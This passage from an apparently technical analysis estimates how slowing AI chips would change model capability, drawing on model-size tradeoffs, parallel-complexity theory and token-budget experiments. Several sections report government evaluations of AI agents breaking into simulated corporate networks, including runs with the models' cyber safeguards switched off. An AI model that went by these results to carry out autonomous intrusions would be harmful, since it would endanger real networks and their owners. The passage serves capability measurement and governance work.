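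Both estimates assume short texts. Models that reason at length build up large key-value caches, and smaller models save much less on those. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argued that earlier studies had overrated small models because they counted arithmetic and left out memory access. They assumed large batches, where many users share the cost of reading the weights. For a single attempt with a short prompt, their cost formula reduces to

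cost = 2PL + (r + I)DL²

P is the number of parameters, L the number of tokens the model writes and D the size of its cache per token. The factor r reflects how many parts of the attention step share each cache entry. I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. The first term covers the arithmetic with the weights. The second covers attending to earlier text, and it grows with the square of L because the cache gets longer with every token.

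In the Qwen3 family of open models, doubling the number of parameters enlarges the cache by only 18%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes. If only the weights counted, generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model would take the same resources as generating about 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter one. With the cache included, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000 tokens with those resources, which gives it few extra tokens to make up for its weaker reasoning.

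Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming problems. They varied how long each model could reason or how many attempts it could make, and calculated the computing resources this would use on Nvidia's B200 chip. The 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient than the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. Below about 14 billion parameters, extra computation was better used to run a larger model than to reason longer or make more attempts. Above that size, longer reasoning and more attempts became worthwhile. The threshold was about 7 billion for the reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on output from its own model.

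Slower memory further weakens the case for small models. Cutting the bandwidth to a fifth multiplies I by five, so reading the cache takes longer relative to the arithmetic. If the Qwen3 trend holds, a model with a fifth of the parameters still has about two-thirds of the cache per token. When cache reading takes most of the time, switching to the smaller model would make long reasoning only about 1.5 times as fast. On this account, a large cloud service would gain little by switching, although Ma and Forzani expect a throttle to push operators towards weaker models. An operator with one chip and few users has more reason to switch, and Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that small models may be the better choice in that setting.

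The threshold also depends on how a model reads its cache. With sparse attention, a model reads only the parts of the cache most relevant to the next token. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that one practical version matched ordinary attention's accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources, and that it made small models competitive again. An operator with slow memory could also use it to keep running a large model, and on long reasoning tasks it might offset most or all of a fivefold cut in memory speed.

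### How much quality a smaller model gives up

Smaller models usually take less computation to train, and extra inference can make up for some of the missing training. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that for most language tasks, a model trained with a tenth as much computation needs 10 to 100 times more inference to perform as well. Where a computer can easily check answers, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

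*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a paper from a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks the rate against public scores for more recent models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the exchange rate as 10^1.4, or about 25 times more inference for a tenth of the training, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. Both also count tokens, and a smaller model does less arithmetic per token, so computation rises by a smaller factor than the token count.

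These figures suggest that an operator who needs the larger model's quality should usually run it and wait. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of training computation increase the model's size and its training data together, so a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. On the same slow chip, the smaller model would produce tokens at most about 3.2 times as fast, but it would need 14 times as many to reach the same score, so it would take more than four times as long. The exception is work that the operator can divide among many chips, such as repeated independent attempts.

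On some tasks, the smaller model never catches up. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off as models use more tokens, and that models with more training score higher at every token budget. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much computation to train and scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations.

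Switching from the larger of these two models to the smaller might not save much time. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The larger uses 5.1 billion and the smaller uses 3.6 billion. For an operator running one agent, switching would therefore reduce the weights read per token by only about 30%, far too little to offset a fivefold slowdown.

The exchange rate also gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown lowers performance under a deadline. Philosopher Toby Ord's Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson's work and estimates that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training. At that rate, cutting the tokens available before the deadline to a fifth would lower performance about as much as cutting training computation by a factor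 of 2.2 to 5. This applies only to tasks where the model was still improving with more tokens.

### Small models with more training

A developer who expects to run a model on slow chips can prepare by training a smaller model on far more data than usual. This is known as overtraining, and it can make the smaller model as good as a larger one. Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that overtraining can cut the computation per token by up to about a factor of five, but that this requires about 16 times more training.

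*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises model size, training data and the number of attempts together, and consistently recommends small, overtrained models. Its results don't directly contradict those of Sadhukhan and colleagues, who compared existing models rather than working out what a developer should train. The 2026 paper also counted only arithmetic and left out memory access, which is where small models lose much of their advantage.

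Few organisations can afford 16 times more training, and developers have already made some of the possible cuts in model size. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that new models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the best size for their training computation.

People who cannot train their own models can wait for better small ones. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At the median, a model five times cheaper to run would match today's performance after about five months. The wait would be longer on throttled chips, because faster hardware causes some of the fall in prices.

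## Complexity theory: work that more chips cannot speed up

An operator who keeps the large model and accepts the wait should get the same results, only later. A general argument from computer science supports this, but it assumes conditions that real systems sometimes don't meet. Separately, the theory of parallel computing explains why extra chips can make up the lost time on some jobs but not on others.

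### Why a slower machine computes the same function

A program's result depends on which operations the machine carries out and in what order, not on how long each one takes. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, therefore counts steps and memory instead of seconds.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, can compute in principle. The results depend on factors such as the number of layers, the numerical precision and the number of tokens the model writes before it answers, but not on clock speed. One result concerns P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An idealised transformer that may write a polynomial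 number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, whatever the chip's speed.

The argument needs four conditions. First, the machine must have enough memory for the weights and the key-value cache. Ma and Forzani's throttles slow the traffic to main memory without reducing the amount of memory, but an older or cheaper chip may have less. In the proofs, a model uses its own text as memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back later, and this text can be as long as necessary. Real models have a limit on its length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If a shortage of memory forces the operator to lower that limit, the model may fail however long it runs. Moving part of the cache to slower storage avoids this but adds delay.

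Second, nothing must cut the model off before it finishes. An agent that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning between two commands pauses for 30 seconds at 100 tokens a second and for 150 seconds at 20. A server that closes idle connections after a minute would disconnect the slower agent during every such pause. The operator can lengthen these timeouts on its own machines, but usually not on someone else's.

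Third, the task must stay the same while the model works. A game against a live opponent, for example, keeps changing. A changing task imposes a deadline, as a timeout does, so it affects only capability within a time limit.

Finally, the operator must not change the model or its precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a fixed number of bits per value, a transformer that writes few or no intermediate tokens cannot reliably tell whether most of the digits in a long string are ones. It can if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the string's length. These theorems concern inputs of ever-increasing length and don't estimate how much a model is harmed by rounding its 16-bit weights to 8 bits. Writing many intermediate tokens also removes much of the limitation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that even with fixed precision,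 a transformer can reproduce any circuit of polynomial size by writing about one token per logic gate.

### Work and depth

Whether more machines can make up for slower ones depends on two properties of a job, which University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, a set of course notes, defines. The work is the total number of operations, or the time the job takes on one processor. The depth, also called the span, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It is the time the job would take on an unlimited number of processors. Utrecht University's *Work & Span* gives the limits for p processors:

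larger of (work ÷ p) and depth ≤ running time ≤ work ÷ p + depth

The lower limit holds because p processors complete at most p operations per step, and an operation cannot start before its inputs exist, however many processors there are. The upper limit holds if no processor is idle while an operation is ready to run.

Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions. Processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which gives a depth of 20. A thousand processors need between 1,000 and 1,020 steps. If every step takes five times as long, using about five times as many processors restores the original time. By contrast, a calculation in which each of a million steps uses the previous result has a depth of a million, and adding a second processor doesn't speed it up.

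On slower hardware, both limits rise by the slowdown factor s. Extra machines can restore the original time only if the job originally took at least s times the minimum time set by its depth. A job that already ran close to that minimum takes about s times as long.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Amdahl (1967) made an early version of this argument against machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this overhead seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought that a dedicated system might halve it, but that the remainder would still limit the machine to five to seven times its sequential speed. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted without nearly equal gains in sequential speed.

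His paper contained no equations. The formula now known as Amdahl's law divides a job into a serial share S and a share that P processors can split perfectly:

speedup = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S) ÷ P)

If 10% of a job is serial, adding chips can never speed it up more than tenfold. If each chip becomes s times slower, a job that took T hours on one fast chip takes s × T × (S + (1 − S) ÷ P) hours on P slow ones, where S is the serial fraction of the job. The table applies this formula to a ten-hour job after a fivefold slowdown.

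| Serial share | Shortest time with unlimited slow chips | Slow chips needed to finish in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no lower limit | 5 |
| 5% | 2.5 hours | 7 |
| 10% | 5 hours | 9 |
| 15% | 7.5 hours | 17 |
| 20% | 10 hours | no number is enough |
| 50% | 25 hours | no number is enough |

The threshold is a serial share of 1 ÷ s, or 20% here. It is harder to meet for an operator who already used many chips, because the parallel part then took up less of the original ten hours.

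The Washington notes describe two ways around the law. Programmers can look for a method with less depth, even if it takes more total work, or they can use the extra processors on a larger problem. With enough slow chips, an attacker could search more programs for flaws in one night than before, but the serial part of each search would still take five times as long.

### A million tokens in a row

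Suppose an agent must write a million tokens to complete a task, and each token depends on the ones before it. This takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second and 27.8 hours at 10 tokens a second. Once spreading the model over more chips no longer raises its speed, additional chips do not shorten the task. They can run more copies of the agent, so at 10 tokens a second a thousand copies could complete a thousand such tasks in the same 27.8 hours.

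Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate how much generating text adds to computational depth. During training, a model with 96 layers can process a passage of 32,768 tokens in 96 steps, one per layer, because it already has the whole text. To write a passage of the same length, it must go through all 96 layers for each token in turn, for a total of 3,145,728 steps.

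Speculative decoding shortens this chain, but only to a limited extent. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proved a ceiling on the speedup from any deterministic method of this kind. The ceiling depends on how many guesses the system can check at once and how unpredictable the model's output is.

Models that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order have more room for parallel work. *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (Anari, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for generating n tokens from such a model in a number of rounds that grows roughly with the square root of n. The square root of a million is 1,000, but the bound also includes the cube of the logarithm of n, which could cancel the saving at that length. *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (Anari, Gao and Rubinstein, 2024) proved that some texts require at least about the cube root of n rounds, or 100 for a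 million tokens. For models that only predict the next token from the preceding ones, as most chatbots do, *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* notes that no parallel speedup is possible in the worst case. Speculative decoding can still speed up generation of predictable text.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The million-token example assumes that the task needs a long chain. Liu and colleagues argue that many important tasks do, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, and that progress on them requires more serial computation.

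Liu and colleagues classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates arranged in layers. Its width corresponds roughly to the number of processors and its depth to the running time. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially. In TC¹ the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, in TC² with the square of the logarithm, and so on. TC is all of these classes together. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so the depth is still small compared with the input. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC and inherently serial if it doesn't.

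A single pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰. A longer prompt makes each layer wider but adds no layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that adding a polynomial number of blank tokens as room for parallel calculation lets an idealised transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it. Running the same layers repeatedly, by contrast, adds depth, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction between workspace and sequential steps.

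Step-by-step reasoning adds depth to a model's computation because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that this helps little when the number of tokens written grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that many sequential problems appear to need a number proportional to that length.

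These classes ignore constant factors, so a fivefold slowdown does not move a model from one to another. Under a deadline, however, the longest chain the model can complete is only a fifth as long.

Liu and colleagues introduce the idea with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill many of the blanks independently of one another, so several players could finish it faster by sharing the work. More players don't speed up a hard puzzle, because each blank depends on others. This difference remains even when many easy puzzles take as much total work as one hard puzzle, as they may.

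More formal examples come from cellular automata, grids of cells that change in steps according to their neighbours. The automaton Rule 110 has only eight rules, yet it can carry out any computation. Finding the state of a cell in a distant row therefore seems to require working through the rows in between. Predicting particles that move and collide under Newton's laws seems to require the same step-by-step work, because an arrangement of ideal billiard balls can act as a computer.

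Machines could try to avoid computing the steps in order by guessing a whole history and checking all its steps at once. Liu and colleagues point out that the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two equally likely outcomes at each step, a 50-step history would take about 10¹⁵ guesses.

Their case that mathematical reasoning must be done in sequence is weaker. They compare solving school word problems, in which some quantities depend on others, to evaluating a large arithmetic circuit, which is among the hardest problems in P to parallelise. The resemblance does not prove that the problems people actually set need many sequential steps, and a typical school problem takes only a few.

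### Where the theory stops

All of this relies on the unproved conjecture that P contains problems outside TC. Most complexity theorists believe it, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, which would be far more surprising. Liu and colleagues accept that their division between serial and parallel problems would not hold if the conjecture were disproved.

They also stress that their results describe the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general even if most practical instances have shortcuts. Under Rule 110, for example, an empty grid stays empty, so you can predict its millionth row without computing the rows before it. Approximate answers may also be good enough. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But approximation doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues constructed a family of decision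 problems in which, if the conjecture holds, every parallel method does arbitrarily badly on some cases.

For problems harder than those in P, the total work may matter more than the depth. Guessing an encryption key takes an enormous number of attempts, but the attempts are independent, so an attacker can fully offset a fivefold slowdown by using five times as many chips.

A long transcript is also poor evidence that a problem is deep. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that the length of a chain of thought corresponds to the size of a circuit, not its depth. A model may write out in sequence calculations that separate machines could have done at the same time. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected to argue that a single long chain can do as much as exponentially many short ones. But Merrill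 and Sabharwal list this problem among those that a transformer with repeated layers can solve in a logarithmic number of repetitions. The long chain in this case comes from how current models work, and a different design could shorten it.

How much of a real task is serial therefore has to be measured, and the experimental results so far conflict. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting across parallel attempts could not match sequential reasoning on long step-by-step tasks, whereas *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel attempts did better than successive ones in mathematics and coding.

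## Token-budget experiments: how success depends on how long a model may work

With a fixed deadline, an agent running five times slower can generate about a fifth as many tokens. Tests that vary the token budget can therefore show how much the slowdown would reduce its success rate, without slowing any chips.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the broadest experiment of this kind in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The experiment, run mainly at AISI, covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three each from Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 lines, attempted five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers reused AISI's existing data on an overlapping set of ten models. Each model attempted every task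 in five independent runs under each set of conditions.

The budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, at least ten times the usual defaults. Whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so it could continue past the limit on how much text it can hold at once. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software reported whether each answer was right; in the other half, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. A run ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

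The table compares the usual budget for each main benchmark with the largest one tested. Where published tests use a range of budgets, it shows the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
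| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two averages are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report uncertainties of plus or minus 11.0 and 10.4 points, and their FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

These gains come from raising the token budget above its usual level, but a slowdown would push it below that level. TerminalBench's official time limits run up to 3.3 hours, in which McFadyen and colleagues' agents used about 7.3 million tokens. A fivefold slowdown would leave them about 1.5 million. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. TerminalBench scores barely rose after 7.3 million tokens, so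 nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark must have come earlier, in the range that a slowed agent would lose.

On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. If the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget, a fivefold cut from 10 million tokens would lower it by about 8 points. At the other extreme, all six models' HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. A fivefold slowdown would lower those scores only if the deadline allowed fewer than about 80,000 tokens at full speed.

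### Why some curves flatten

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

remaining growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

All six models tested on TerminalBench were still gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when they reached 10 million tokens. All ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at least that fast at 50 million.

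Many runs never reached the token cap. Without feedback, 92–100% of the runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. More time or faster hardware would not help a model that is stuck repeating itself.

Extra tokens help most when an agent can find out whether its work is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the software marked each answer and by 8.3 when it didn't. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) reports a larger contrast for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on 15 hard programming tasks. When the agent revised its code in response to feedback, it solved 57.8% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 93.3% with 5,000. With reasoning alone, the same increase raised success from 60% to 73.3%. Making several attempts and keeping the best one gave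 about 80% at either budget.

The sample and token budgets are small, but the results suggest that the tasks a slowdown affects most include some dangerous ones. An agent attacking a computer system gets constant feedback, because each command either works or fails.

### Cyberattack tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests the institute ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed the results of such tests. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

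Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when their budget rose fivefold, from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If an agent had just enough time to use 50 million tokens, a fivefold slowdown would prevent it from solving those tasks before the deadline, but it would solve them if given five times as long.

More generally, AISI found that success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget. If S(N) is the success rate with N tokens and b is a constant, then

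S(N) = a + b log N

S(N) − S(N ÷ 5) = b log 5

The second line doesn't contain N, so cutting the token budget fivefold lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points anywhere on the rising part of the curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or two fivefold steps, so each step adds 12.5 points. If inference were five times slower, a model with time for 50 million tokens would fall from 30% to 17.5%, losing less than half of its success rate. A model with time for only 10 million would lose more than half, falling from 17.5% to 5%.

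Cost would not prevent such long runs. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

The short tasks test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into and take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

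No model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An agent that could use 100 million tokens before its deadline at full speed could use only 20 million after a fivefold slowdown, so on this evidence it would miss the deadline every time. It would need at least 50% more time to have any chance. The slowdown reduces success much more here than on the short tasks because the attack must complete every stage to succeed.

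Some models fail for reasons other than speed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled despite its budget of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the next step was too hard or the model could not sustain such a long plan.

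### The time horizon with a fifth of the tokens

AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimates how long each short cybersecurity task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks. For the most capable models, AISI puts the horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

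A power law gives an estimate for the budgets in between. If the horizon H grows as N^α, the two figures determine α:

α = log(14 ÷ 2) ÷ log(50 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 0.65

H(10 million) = 14 ÷ 5^0.65 ≈ 4.9 hours

If a model has time to use 50 million tokens at full speed, a fivefold slowdown would leave it time for only 10 million, and would therefore shorten its horizon from 14 hours to about 5. Running it for five times as long would restore the horizon to 14 hours. AISI also reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of token budgets. By the same calculation, that model's horizon would be about an hour and a half with 10 million tokens.

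Under a fixed deadline, this loss equals several months of AI progress. AISI had estimated that the horizon at a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. Cutting the horizon from 14 hours to 4.9 reverses about one and a half doublings, or seven months of progress at that rate. The newest models have exceeded the trend, so the actual delay may be shorter.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. In its earlier analysis, AISI capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens, partly because the newest models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. That is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours, and it suggests that the newest models might lose less from a tight budget than the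 calculation implies.

The estimate of 5 hours is uncertain, because other AISI data give a wide range of results. AISI's rough guide is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. On those figures, a fivefold cut in tokens would shorten the longest task an agent could complete by a factor of about 2.5. But AISI also gives a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for the relationship between task length and tokens. If tokens grow as task length raised to that power, the same cut would shorten the longest task by a factor of 5 to 10, from 14 hours to between 1.4 and 2.8 hours.

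### From tokens to hours

These budgets do not convert directly into running time, because they count the text an agent reads as well as what it writes. Each time an agent acts, it sends its whole history back to the model, and all of it counts again. If an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,300 tokens to the history, including 500 that the model writes, the count reaches about 6.5 million, although the model has written only 50,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the writing takes 17 minutes. A server that keeps the history in its key-value cache spends little time processing the tokens the model reads.

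For short runs, a fivefold slowdown can therefore cut the token count by much more than a factor of five. After 20 of the 100 turns, the agent in this example has used about 270,000 tokens, only 4% of the final count, because its history is still short. Over longer runs, repeated summarising keeps the history from growing indefinitely, so the count rises more steadily with time. At tens of millions of tokens, it is reasonable to approximate a fivefold slowdown as a fivefold cut in tokens.

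TerminalBench gives a rough way to convert tokens to time. If 7.3 million tokens correspond to 3.3 hours, an agent processes about 610 tokens a second, most of them presumably re-read. At that rate, 50 million tokens would take about 23 hours, and the minimum of 30 million for The Last Ones would take about 14. A fivefold slowdown would lengthen these times to almost five and almost three days, or less if the agent spent part of the time waiting for commands to finish. The rate varies with the model, the task and the service running it, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

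Longer projects would face longer delays. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs from scratch, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Generating a billion tokens would take 19 days at 610 tokens a second, or about three months after a fivefold slowdown.

A few experiments measure time directly. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write tasks that are suitably difficult for another model. When Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent could not judge a draft's difficulty by reasoning alone, so it had to run the other model on the draft and revise the draft based on the results. Most of the benefit came from repeating this process. With a three-hour limit, a fourfold slowdown of the whole process would presumably undo most of the gain. Slowing only the agent would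 have a smaller effect, since the other model would still run at full speed.

The most recent example is Zero Energy, a harder range than The Last Ones with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The range had no security team watching for intruders.

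A fivefold slowdown would stretch GPT-6.2 Astra's median run to at most 77 hours. A single update to the model had cut the time by a factor of 2.8, so the slowed run would still take less than twice as long as its predecessor's at full speed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

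### Why newer models lose more from a tight budget

McFadyen and colleagues looked at three ways one generation of models can improve on the last: solving tasks that earlier models could not, solving the same tasks more reliably, or solving them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it.

Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and most of the improvement on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short cybersecurity tasks came from solving harder problems. They were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. They generated fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

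Hard tasks usually take more tokens, so a tight budget prevents many of the newest model's additional successes but barely changes an older model's score. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early on The Last Ones, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Neither more time nor a modest slowdown would have changed its score much. AISI found that the leading models' cybersecurity horizon had grown about 60% faster over the previous year when measured with a budget of 50 million tokens per task rather than 2.5 million.

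A newer model may still perform better even if a smaller token budget hurts it more. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on designing the layout of analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. The stronger model used about a third as many tokens, so giving a weaker model more time may not let it catch up.

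### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Some models do worse when they reason for longer, but McFadyen and colleagues' main curves cannot show this. The researchers scored each run by its best answer so far, so a run's score could never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

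*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks designed to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. One set describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many items there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, and in one version of the code task it improved with more reasoning.

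The researchers either asked the model for more or less reasoning, or let it choose the length and compared its shorter and longer attempts at the same question. On questions with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only when it chose the length itself. In that setup, confusion may have caused the long reasoning, so a shorter limit might not have helped.

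Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their other tasks to expose weaknesses, so the declines on those tasks do not suggest that most work suffers from extra reasoning. A slower chip would not by itself shorten the reasoning. An operator would have to ask for less, which is also possible on a fast chip. Stopping the model partway through could leave it with no answer.

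Later work also finds that the effect depends on the task. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) set a 300-token limit for models that interpret images. The limit usually lowered accuracy, but longer reasoning either did not help or reduced it on one test of everyday scenes, and often on another of visual illusions and false perceptions.

Developers can sometimes train a model to need less reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model's accuracy fell sharply as it reasoned for longer without such training. After training that rewarded sound reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Generating those tokens takes less than a second at 50 tokens a second, and about four seconds after a fivefold slowdown.

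## Repeated sampling and search: trading attempts for time

The token-budget experiments mostly gave an agent one long run at each task. An operator can instead use the same computation for many separate attempts. Separate attempts suit slow hardware better because they can run at the same time on different machines.

### Ways to use many attempts

*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani et al., 2025) compares the common methods. In best-of-n, the model makes n attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the operator keeps the highest-scoring one. The checker may be a program that runs tests or another model trained to judge answers. Majority voting needs no checker because the operator takes the most common answer. Tree search scores unfinished work. In beam search, a common form of tree search, the model writes several possible next steps for each partial solution,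 a second model scores them, and only the best few continue to the next round.

A system with more throughput can fit in more attempts or branches before a deadline, which gives it more chances to find a right answer. Extra machines make up for lost speed well in best-of-n and voting, where no attempt has to wait for another. Beam search, by contrast, has to wait for scores at every step. Huang and colleagues trained a system to choose a method for each mathematics question, running a small model on a single A100. When the penalty for delay was small, the system often chose beam search, the most accurate method. As they raised the penalty, it moved most questions to faster methods. A slower chip would also push an operator with a deadline toward faster methods.

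### How the chance of success grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

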